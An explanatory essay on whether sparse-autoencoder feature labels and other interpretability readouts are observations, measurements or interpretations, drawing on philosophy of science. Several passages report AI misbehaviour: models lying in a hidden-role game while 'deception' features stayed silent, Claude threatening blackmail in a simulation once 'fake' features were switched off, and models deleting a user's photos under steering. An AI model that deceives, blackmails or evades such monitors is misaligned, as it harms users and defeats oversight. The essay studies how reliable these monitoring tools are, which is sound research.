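# Whether feature labels and other interpretability readouts are observations or interpretations

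## What interpretability methods read out of a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model answers a question by computing very many unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers turn some of these numbers into statements in ordinary language, such as "this feature stands for deception" or "the model suspects it is being tested". A *readout* is anything an interpretability method reports about a model's internals, from a single number to a full sentence. Part of a readout records what the network computed, and the rest is someone's interpretation of that record. Because the same sentence contains both, it is easy to trust the interpretation as much as the record.

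### Activations and neurons

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the numbers by adding to them. The list at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*. Researchers treat an activation as a vector in a space with one dimension per number, and they speak of directions in that space.

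Inside each layer, a component called attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the feed-forward step as

$$h = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{h}\,W_1)\,W_2$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the output of attention, $W_1$ is a table of learned weights that widens it, typically to four times its length, "act" is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original length. A neuron is one of the numbers in the widened list, together with the column of $W_1$ that produces it. It fires when its value is positive.

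Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, so the concepts interfere little as long as few are present at once.

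Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one kind only, the model predicts the next token perfectly for that kind and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two kinds.

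### How a sparse autoencoder produces a coefficient

If concepts lie along directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The best-known tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. The *encoder* takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes one number for every feature $i$:

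$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Most of the results are zero, and the full list of them is the *sparse code*. The *decoder* then adds up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its number, to get an approximation of the original activation:

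$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\;\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\;\right]$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises heavy use of the features. The researcher picks $\lambda$ to set the balance between them. Neither term measures meaning, but researchers hope that directions which reconstruct activations accurately without heavy use of the features will also be ones that people can understand.

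The learned set of directions is the *dictionary*. A *feature* is one of these directions, together with a coefficient that shows how strongly it is active. Some authors prefer the term "latent" because people use "feature" for several different ideas, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

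After training, a feature is identified only by an index number. A person or, usually now, another language model then reads the feature's *top-activating examples*, the passages on which it is most strongly active, and writes a short description called the *label*.

### Observation, measurement and interpretation

The ordinary meanings of "observation", "measurement" and "interpretation" are adequate here. A nurse makes an observation when she sees that a patient is flushed, because she notes that something is the case. She makes a measurement when she takes the patient's temperature and gets 39.2 degrees, using a fixed procedure that assigns a number on an agreed scale. If she concludes that the patient has influenza, she makes an interpretation, which is a claim about what the flush and the temperature are signs of, and other illnesses would fit them too.

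In most sciences, much can go wrong during measurement, before anyone interprets the data. An electrode in a brain records only a small share of the cells, with noise, and nobody can replay the same moment to check the recording. A researcher with access to a neural network can copy the exact numbers the computation uses, as many as storage allows, and can run the same input again.

The copy of the activations is nearly exact but not perfectly repeatable. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the last digits, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. That order can change with the number of requests a graphics processor handles together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect in three open models. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of the activations at the end of the prompt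 were identical to the last bit in two of the models, and in the third they differed by about five parts in ten million. With bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, changing the number of simultaneous requests changed the activations by roughly 1%. This changed only 0.076% of the verdicts at the prompt from probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations.

Rounding matters more once the model generates text, because it can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Khatri found that in bfloat16, a quarter of the paired runs had diverged by the twentieth generated token. After two runs diverge, their activations come from different texts. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by storing the exact text with the activations or by using deterministic software. *DiFR* (2025) reports that such software gives identical results as long as the model, implementation and device stay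 fixed. Recording errors are therefore seldom the reason a readout is wrong.

### Six levels of claim in one readout

Suppose a model tells a user it has run some tests, and a researcher who has looked inside the model reports, "the deception feature is active at 4.2 on this token". Reports of this form are common. A reader can interpret this one in at least six ways, each going further beyond the recorded numbers than the last.

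| Level of claim | What the readout asserts at that level |
|---|---|
| Recording | At this layer and token, the network computed this vector. |
| Coefficient | For that vector, this dictionary gives the feature a value of 4.2. |
| Pattern | Across many texts, the feature is active on passages of a certain kind. |
| Meaning | What those passages share is deception, so the label fits. |
| Role | The feature's activity helped to produce the model's output. |
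| Belief | The model knows the tests were not run and intends to mislead the user. |

The recording is false if the vector came from a different layer, token or version of the model than the one reported, or if the number format failed. For example, when Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in a 16-bit format with a limited range, 80% of the stored data turned out not to be numbers. Anyone with the same model and text can check a recording by running the model on the text again.

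The coefficient is wrong if someone calculated it incorrectly, for example by skipping a rescaling step or applying a dictionary to a layer it was not trained on. Even a correct value of 4.2 has meaning only relative to its dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the scale of the coefficients depends on the convention for the length of the decoder directions. A coefficient reported without that convention is like a temperature without a unit. A second dictionary trained on the same activations may also contain no such feature. The first coefficient would still be correct, but only as a description of the activation in terms of the first dictionary's features.

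A claim about the pattern in a feature's activations generalises beyond a single token, so new texts can make it false. For example, the top-activating examples may all be scenes of betrayal while a random sample of weaker activations consists of courtroom dialogue. The claim is both that the feature is active only on passages that fit the pattern and that it is active on most of them. Top-activating examples are evidence about the first part, but they don't show passages where the feature should have been active and was not.

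A label can be false even when the feature tracks a real pattern, because the same passages usually allow several descriptions. Templeton and colleagues list a feature under the heading "treacherous turns", an AI-safety term for a system that cooperates while it is weak and turns on its overseers once it is strong. The passages they print concern a company that changes its conduct after an acquisition closes, a platform that brings in advertising once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise after a confession. "Going back on one's word after gaining the advantage" would fit them just as well without sounding alarming. The label "deception" is also ambiguous, because a feature could track talk about deception or the act of deceiving. For an auditor's purposes, the label is false if the feature stays inactive while the model deceives.

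*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case, in which language models played a party game that rewards the player with a hidden role for lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Google model with a public dictionary of features, those with machine-written labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, so the lies could not have been identified from those labels. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The study is small and preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and it leaves open whether the labels are wrong or lying is a computation that no single feature captures.

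To say that a feature helped produce an output is to make a causal claim, which is false if the model would have written the same words without the feature, even if the feature was active. Strong activity is a poor guide to whether a feature had an effect. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed features one at a time to measure their effect on the answer, Sacramento. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was one of the five most influential but ranked seventieth by activity. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but one such case is enough to show that "active at 4.2" does not establish a causal role. Removing a feature can also understate its role. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature the model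 uses may look dispensable when another pathway can do the same work.

The last claim attributes a state of mind to the model. For it to be true, the model must have represented that the tests were not run and written the sentence to make the user think they were. The claim is false if the model was mistaken, or if it was writing a liar's line for a story at the user's request, and the feature might be active at 4.2 in both cases. Templeton and colleagues warn against this inference. They suggest that a model may use features for emotions while telling someone that it has none, and a feature for harmful AI while explaining that it was trained to be harmless. They also distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Whether a language model can have beliefs or intentions is a philosophical question that measuring a feature's activation cannot settle.

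Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. An intervention may change the output as intended even if the feature's label is wrong, and a label may perfectly predict the activity of a feature that doesn't affect the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, therefore call for different tests depending on whether researchers claim to describe a feature, predict something with it, explain a mechanism or control behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers from across the field, treat descriptions as hypotheses and acknowledge that interpretability researchers have commonly presented them as conclusions.

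### What rests on such sentences

The review by Sharkey and colleagues lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition as one of the field's aims, and Khatri notes that companies already use probes to monitor for misuse. An auditor who writes that a model "showed no deceptive intent" because a deception feature stayed inactive is inferring the model's state of mind from a coefficient. The inactive features in the party game show how wrong that inference could be.

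Some conclusions in research on machine consciousness also depend on feature labels. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to keep its focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious. While it answered, they turned features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" up or down. The model nearly always said yes with the features turned down, and far less often with them turned up. The paper does not claim direct evidence of consciousness. If the features govern honesty, the result suggests that the denials are the dishonest answers, but that inference depends on the labels being correct. If the features track something else, such as a guarded manner of answering, their effect on the answers would not support a conclusion about honesty. The news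 site The Decoder reported that the features can be adjusted to raise or lower the model's tendency to role-play or deceive, which treats the labels as established fact.

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested the same model with features from the same company, Goodfire, and a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" appears in both studies. In the party game, the model went on lying about its role whether they turned that feature fully down or fully up, while turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The two results are compatible, since a feature can affect answers about consciousness without affecting lies in a game. But a label that mentions tactical deception should predict an effect on tactical deception, and in the game that prediction failed.

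Press reports make stronger claims. In July 2026, NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* covered an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could resort to blackmail in a simulated scenario. The researchers had found internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they switched these patterns off, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it had not done before. This is evidence that the patterns play a role in the model's behavior, and it is stronger evidence than most readouts have. The article presents the result as a discovery that AI can tell when it is being tested, and quotes an expert who worries that a model might put protecting its own interests first.

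In *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, published in Fortune in October, Lake (2026) reported on a signal that made models delete a user's family photos when researchers turned it up. According to the article's summary, the study does not show that AI can suffer, and someone had already used the researchers' code to build an "AI torture chamber".

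## Deciding what kind of claim a readout makes

Researchers who agree on every number in an experiment can still disagree about what a feature label is. They may regard the label "deception" as a report of something seen in the model, a hypothesis that new texts could refute, the result of a measurement, or just a convenient name for finding and adjusting a feature. Each view calls for different evidence before anyone relies on the label. Philosophers of science have long had the same disagreement about microscopes, thermometers and questionnaires, and several of their arguments also apply to neural networks.

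### Seeing through an instrument

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen counted something as observable only if people could perceive it without an instrument. The moons of Jupiter qualify, since a traveller could go there and look at them. But he denied that a biologist sees a cell through a microscope, since nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium to look at one directly. On this view, according to Larraín (2024), we can claim only that we see images through a microscope, and we may stay agnostic about what they are images of.

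In the chapter "Microscopes" of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking replied that people learn to see through a microscope by doing things with it. A beginner cannot tell a dust particle from a fruit fly's salivary gland until he has dissected a fly under the lens. A biologist becomes sure that part of a cell is really there when she pushes a glass needle into it, turns a screw and watches fluid come out of the tip.

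Hacking also relied on agreement between instruments that work by different physics. An electron microscope shows small dark spots in blood platelets, and a fluorescence microscope shows spots in the same places. It would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern. Another of his arguments uses tiny metal grids with lettered squares, which technicians make by drawing the grid large, shrinking it photographically and depositing metal on the result. Every kind of microscope shows the same letters in the same squares, and the viewers know what is there because they made the grid.

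In *Experience generalized*, John Norton argues that the authority of experience always came from an unbroken physical connection between a thing and its record, never from the human senses as such. This standard suits neural networks well because every step from an activation to a feature's coefficient is a known calculation, which gives the coefficient an unbroken connection to the activation it describes. Van Fraassen's distinction between what people can and cannot perceive unaided is less helpful here. Nobody could perceive an activation unaided, so the recording and the label both count as unobservable, even though anyone can check the recording by rerunning the model and the label may be wrong.

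The observation view has more trouble with the label, because the calculations produce only a number, and the word "deception" comes from someone who read a set of passages. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that researchers know a network's weights and can compute everything it does exactly, though "exactly" is slightly too strong given rounding. Yet the features that would explain the network's behaviour, they write, are unseen entities that researchers must posit, as physicists posited subatomic particles.

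Being able to manipulate something does not show that its label is correct. Hacking held that an unobservable entity is real if scientists can manipulate it carefully to study something else. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, finds five possible readings of his case for this, and on one of them it is not an argument at all. Even on a generous reading, manipulation shows only that something is there. A biologist can inject fluid into the right part of a cell while calling that part by the wrong name, and a researcher can steer a model with a direction she has mislabelled.

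### Theory in the observation

Some philosophers object that people never simply see what is there. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), N. R. Hanson imagined Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill, watching the dawn. Tycho, who believes the Earth stands still, sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a sun that stays put. Thomas Kuhn made a similar point in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) about a gas that Joseph Priestley saw as air without phlogiston and Antoine Lavoisier saw as oxygen. Philosophers call this dependence of observation on earlier concepts and assumptions *theory-ladenness*.

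Feature labels are full of theory. A reader who knows the term "treacherous turn" can see one in a passage about a company that changes its conduct after an acquisition, where a business reporter would see an ordinary takeover. Theory also enters before anyone reads a passage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a researcher who trains an SAE has already assumed that few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition. Two popular variants, TopK and JumpReLU, set small coefficients to zero, so anyone who uses them also assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it is impossible to drop all such assumptions, as some researchers would like to, because an algorithm that assumes nothing about the structure of the data has no basis for separating one concept from another.

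Hacking resisted the idea that theory pervades everything people see through a microscope. He wrote that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one, and the theory they need comes from optics, which makes no assumptions about cells. This argument is weaker for SAEs, because they assume that networks represent concepts sparsely and additively, and researchers use them to study how networks represent concepts.

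The fact that a reading depends on theory is not enough reason to distrust it. Someone who measures a table with a metal rod in warm weather has to correct for the rod's expansion using a theoretical equation, and the measurement would be less accurate without that correction.

What matters is whether the assumptions settle the answer in advance. Let $H$ be the claim under test, $A$ the assumptions behind the instrument, and $r$ the reading. The reading favours the claim to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

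$$\frac{P(r \mid H, A)}{P(r \mid \text{not } H, A)}$$

A reading can depend on theory throughout and still be strong evidence, because the same assumptions are used to judge how likely the reading would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The reading is worthless as evidence if those assumptions make it equally likely in both cases. For example, a language model asked what twenty passages have in common will nearly always give an answer, so the existence of a fluent label is weak evidence that the passages have anything in common.

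Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, makes a related point about nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which scientists use to find the shapes of proteins. The method depends heavily on the theory of atomic nuclei. But that theory applies to all proteins alike and does not imply what shape a particular protein has, so NMR can help decide between rival shapes.

However, the ratio depends on these assumptions, which may be false. To test them, researchers need an instrument that relies on different assumptions. For instance, X-ray crystallography examines proteins in crystals, whereas NMR examines them in solution. According to Mitchell, the turning point for NMR came in 1970, when Kurt Wüthrich showed that the two methods could yield similar structures. Repeating an experiment with the same kind of instrument is a weaker test. Hacking recounts that even in the 1860s, people seriously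 debated whether globules seen through microscopes were part of living tissue. The globules were artefacts, and a second lens with the same fault would have shown them too. Similarly, two SAEs with the same training objective share the assumption of sparsity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an SAE and a method without that assumption.

### A label as a hypothesis

"Saving the Phenomena" (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes data from phenomena, both of which people often call observations. To find the melting point of lead, a chemist takes many thermometer readings. They vary because of impurities in the sample and quirks of the thermometer, and perhaps none of them equals the true value. These readings are *data*, from which the chemist infers a *phenomenon*, the stable fact that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. A theory of metals should explain the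 melting point, but it does not have to explain why a particular reading was a little high.

A feature's coefficients on particular tokens are data in this sense. They contain almost no noise, but they depend on the researcher's choice of dictionary and texts. The label is a claim about a phenomenon, and therefore a hypothesis that further data could refute. This view is attractive because it gives researchers a next step, which is to derive predictions from the label and check them.

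Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this requirement into their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the mechanisms behind a network's outputs. A valid explanation must concern the network itself rather than the software around it. It must also refer to real entities in the network, trace a causal path from step to step, and make predictions that could fail. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the model's. By this standard, a label such as "deception" is at most part of an explanation, because it doesn't imply any particular activations at the next layer.

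How easily could someone patch a failing label? Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper, borrow a test from the physicist David Deutsch, who asked that good explanations be hard to vary. They give an explanation $E$ the score

$$hv(E) = \log P(\mathbf{x} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where the first term measures how well $E$ fits the data $\mathbf{x}$ behind it and $k(E)$ measures its complexity. $E$ is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. Suppose that a feature labelled "deception" is also active on courtroom dialogue. The label "deception or courtroom dialogue" fits better but is more complex. If the gain in fit outweighs the added complexity, the new label is preferable. A label that collects one exception after another pays for each of them. The score does depend on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that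 different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently.

The main difficulty with treating labels as hypotheses is that several can fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and published seemingly valid explanations of the same model, although the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other. One way to test competing labels is to find texts that one label fits and the other doesn't. For example, "deception" and "going back on one's word" both fit a broken promise, but only "deception" fits a forged signature, so the feature's coefficient on a story about forgery would be evidence against one of them. Until someone runs such a test, the choice between the labels depends partly on personal preference.

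### A label as the result of a measurement

Anyone who runs this kind of test assumes that the coefficient is a good guide to what the model represents. Early users of thermometers had to make a similar assumption when they inferred temperature $T$ from the volume $V$ of a liquid using some function $T = f(V)$. To check the function, they needed to know the temperature already, but they could measure it only with thermometers.

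Hasok Chang describes how scientists got out of this circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They first used sensations of hot and cold to check that the liquid in a thermometer rose and fell roughly as it should. Thermometers then proved more consistent than sensations, so scientists trusted the thermometers when the two disagreed. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming that any of them was right, requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air at different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, and he did not need a theory of heat to choose them.

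Chang's general principle, which he calls minimalist overdetermination, is to obtain the same value in more than one way with as few extra assumptions as possible. Mitchell objects that what scientists assume matters more than how much. She prefers two conditions that the philosopher Eran Tal sets for successful calibration. The results of different instruments must agree within their stated uncertainties, and those uncertainties must come from an adequate model of each instrument.

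Researchers can apply Regnault's test to features by training a second dictionary and checking whether the same feature reappears. It may not, and even if it does, this is only a first step, because thermometers can agree with one another and all be measuring something other than temperature.

Tal's conditions rely on a distinction between indications and outcomes, which his encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* explains. An *indication* is the final state of an instrument, such as the digits on a display. An *outcome* is a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with 68% probability. People need a model of the measurement process to infer an outcome from an indication. This model is a simplified description of the object, the instrument and their surroundings. In *The Epistemology of Measurement*, Tal defines measuring a physical quantity as estimating a parameter's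 value in such a model. The same indications can therefore support different outcomes, depending on how people model the process.

A feature coefficient of 4.2 is an indication, or instrument reading, from which a researcher infers an outcome such as "the model represents deception at this token" by making assumptions about the dictionary and the label. Even a large dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained. If she assumes that the unexplained part contains nothing about deception and that the label is right, she can take a coefficient of zero to mean that the model represented no deception. Without those assumptions, she can conclude only that this feature was inactive. A measured mass comes with a margin of error, but the statement that the deception feature is active at 4.2 doesn't include an estimate of how uncertain the inference from the coefficient to deception is.

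Even if every outcome depends on a model of the measurement, *Measurement in Science* holds that it is reasonable to attribute a result to the object, rather than to one instrument or one set of assumptions, under two conditions. The assumptions must fit what people otherwise know about the quantity, and the outcomes must agree across instruments, environments and models.

Psychological tests resemble feature labels more closely than thermometers do, because they too attach a familiar word to a hidden property. The Rasch model, which psychologists use to calibrate questionnaires, relates the probability $P$ of a correct answer to the person's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

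$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

Questionnaire answers can fit this equation well even if the questions measure a different ability from the intended one. Similarly, an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even if none of its labels are right. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. This is one account of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is named for. To meet Borsboom's standard for a deception feature, someone auditing an AI system would have to vary whether the model is deceiving someone, keep the topic fixed, and check whether the coefficient changes accordingly.

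Joel Michell makes a more basic criticism of psychological measurement. He argues that psychologists assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities and have never seriously tested the assumption. The same criticism applies to SAE features. If a feature labeled "deception" has a coefficient of 4.2 on one passage and 2.1 on another, the SAE's training gives no reason to think the first passage is twice as deceptive.

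### A label as a useful tool

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by not claiming that labels are true. They can treat a label as a name and judge it only by how well it helps people find a feature, steer with it or filter texts. Van Fraassen took a similar view of scientific theories, holding that to accept a theory is to believe only its claims about observable things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list practical tasks on which researchers have tested SAE features, such as removing knowledge from a model and building robust classifiers, but they count usefulness as only one of several virtues of an explanation.

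The best argument for the tool view is that people divide up a complex system according to what they want to do with it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the common assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Life scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the real one. When a larger dictionary splits one feature into several narrower ones, the split may reflect a choice about the level of detail, though researchers often treat it as an anomaly because they expect a single correct set of features. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different purposes to call for different decompositions.

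Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on who wants it. An engineer who needs a crude way to steer a model can accept less detail than one who must guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi repeat another researcher's maxim that anyone interpreting a network does so at some chosen scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. The best explanation also depends on the concepts the interpreter already has. But they insist that explanations refer to real entities, and argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structures, whereas Williams and colleagues see no need for a unique ideal explanation.

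A label can depend on the purpose it serves and still have to be true. A road map and a geological map of the same valley serve different people and leave out different things, but a road that does not exist is a mistake on any map. Williams and colleagues argue about which parts to pick out, which leaves open whether a given description of a part is true.

The tool view gives little help to someone who relies on a label in a situation where nobody has tried it. An auditor who reports that no deception feature was active is making a claim about the model, and the label's usefulness elsewhere does not support that claim. The view also demands more evidence than it may seem to, because someone has to show that the label works. The deception labels in the party game that DeLeeuw and colleagues ran would not meet that standard, because the features with those labels were useless for finding the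 lies.

### Vehicle and content

Part of the confusion about labels comes from the word "feature", which researchers use for two different things. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. In some sentences a feature is a direction in the network's activation space, and in others it is something in the picture, such as a dog's snout or the colour red. Philosophers of mind distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the land is their content.

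A feature in an SAE's dictionary is a candidate vehicle for content, and its label is a claim about what that content is. A researcher can establish that a direction matters by measuring it and intervening on it, but to establish what it represents, she also needs a view of what gives an internal state its content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things. Possible answers include its relation to inputs, its relation to behaviour and its structural resemblance to something outside the system. These answers can lead to different labels. For example, a feature might be active on passages about deception and make the model more guarded when amplified. A researcher could label it "deception" based on the inputs that activate it, or "guardedness" based on its effects.

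Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which cover both inputs and effects. First, for activations $h(\mathbf{x})$ to represent a property $Z$ of the input, they must carry information about it, meaning that the mutual information $I(h(\mathbf{x}); Z)$ is high enough for a probe to recover $Z$. Second, the model must use this information, so that removing it makes the model worse at a relevant task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible. If a researcher copies the information about $Z$ from one input into the activations for an input that lacks $Z$, the model should become more likely to treat that input as having it. This criterion excludes mere traces such as footprints, which carry information about a foot but cannot misrepresent one. Top-activating examples provide evidence only about the first criterion.

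The label "deception" needs still more support, because it describes an act, not just a property of a text. To deceive, on a standard definition that Williams and colleagues discuss, is to cause a false belief intentionally, and to lie is to assert something one does not believe. Both definitions refer to states of mind, so some researchers have looked for beliefs inside the model. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such classifiers generalised poorly. They also argued that an internal state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that fits its content. Other researchers then built better datasets and added interventions.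 Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four criteria for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

A label can also be correct and still group things that an auditor should keep apart. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that conceals a dangerous capability from regulators, a second that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third that withholds a diagnosis for chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. All three hide information, so a researcher might label them all "deceptive", but developers should remove only the first.

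### Designating a feature without interpreting it

A researcher can know a great deal about an internal property of a model without knowing what it represents. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) base a research programme on this possibility in *Xeno-Interpretability*. To *designate* a property is to specify which one it is, by an index number, coordinates or a procedure that isolates it, while to *interpret* it is to say in human concepts what distinction it encodes. A researcher has identified a property experimentally once she can locate it, reproduce its activation pattern and intervene on it with stable effects, none of which requires a label.

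Pierucci and colleagues suspect that some properties have no adequate label. They imagine a feature that responds to insincere promises in conversation, to musical cadences that mislead the listener, to legal exceptions that alter how a rule is read and to late branches that change what a program returns. "Violated expectation" is a fair approximation, but the network might be using a more precise distinction for which people have no concept. They call such cases *xeno-representations*. If $M$ contains the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ contains those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, then the xeno-representations are whatever is left:

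$$X = M \setminus H$$

Their mathematical argument does not show that $X$ has any members. People can write only countably many finite descriptions, whereas a continuous space of activations has uncountably many subsets, so some subsets have no description. But real networks store numbers with finite precision, so a network has a finite number $N$ of possible states, which form $2^N$ subsets. Each subset could in principle be described by listing its members, though the list might be far too long to use. Most of these subsets are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any subsets that people cannot name. They also expect a model's concepts to overlap largely with human ones, since models learn mainly from human writing.

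Their point about method is more persuasive. Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside networks, but those are mostly what they search for. Probes need labelled examples, and researchers commonly judge even the results of methods that don't start from labels by whether people can label them. Successful labelling is therefore weak evidence that networks divide up the world as people do.

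A xeno-representation would be hard to recognise, since a feature may lack a good label only because nobody has thought of one. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures whose effects stay stable under intervention while their proposed labels keep changing. Poor labelling would produce the same signs, and they concede that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. They also mention the opposite problem: in experiments by Menon and colleagues on formal languages, SAE features correlated with interpretable properties of the input but had limited causal effect on the computation.

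## Recording activations and choosing the units

Researchers make many decisions before they have a feature to label. They choose which layer to record, which tokens to record at and what text to run through the model. Then they describe the recording using either the network's neurons or directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If they use an SAE, they also set the size of its dictionary and how many features may be active at once. The recorded numbers are exact, but each decision affects which features there are to label.

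### Layer, token and text

The best place to record depends on the claim. Recording the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds to, shows what information has accumulated by that point. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recording the output of one attention or feed-forward component shows what that component contributes.

Researchers can sometimes spot an unsuitable layer by replacing the model's original activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did this with Meta's Llama-3-8B and a syllogism that should end in the word "silent". With the reconstruction at layer 12, the model predicted an exclamation mark, and one of the most active features promoted the fragments "isses", "/full" and "ARRIER". With the reconstruction at layer 24, it predicted "silent", and a strongly active feature promoted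 "silent", "silence" and "quiet". The comparison somewhat favours late layers because it describes features by the output words they promote, and late layers are closest to the output.

The choice of token matters because the same word can be a different token depending on where it appears. In the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, "for" at the start of a line and "for" after an indent are separate tokens. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) reports that their input vectors are as unrelated as a random pair. If a readout changes when only the indentation changes, the researcher may have recorded something about spacing.

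Researchers also leave some activations out of training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the marker token that opens each text and every activation more than ten times the reference length. Otherwise, a few enormous activations would dominate the squared error. But a coefficient calculated at an excluded position describes a kind of activation that the dictionary was not trained on.

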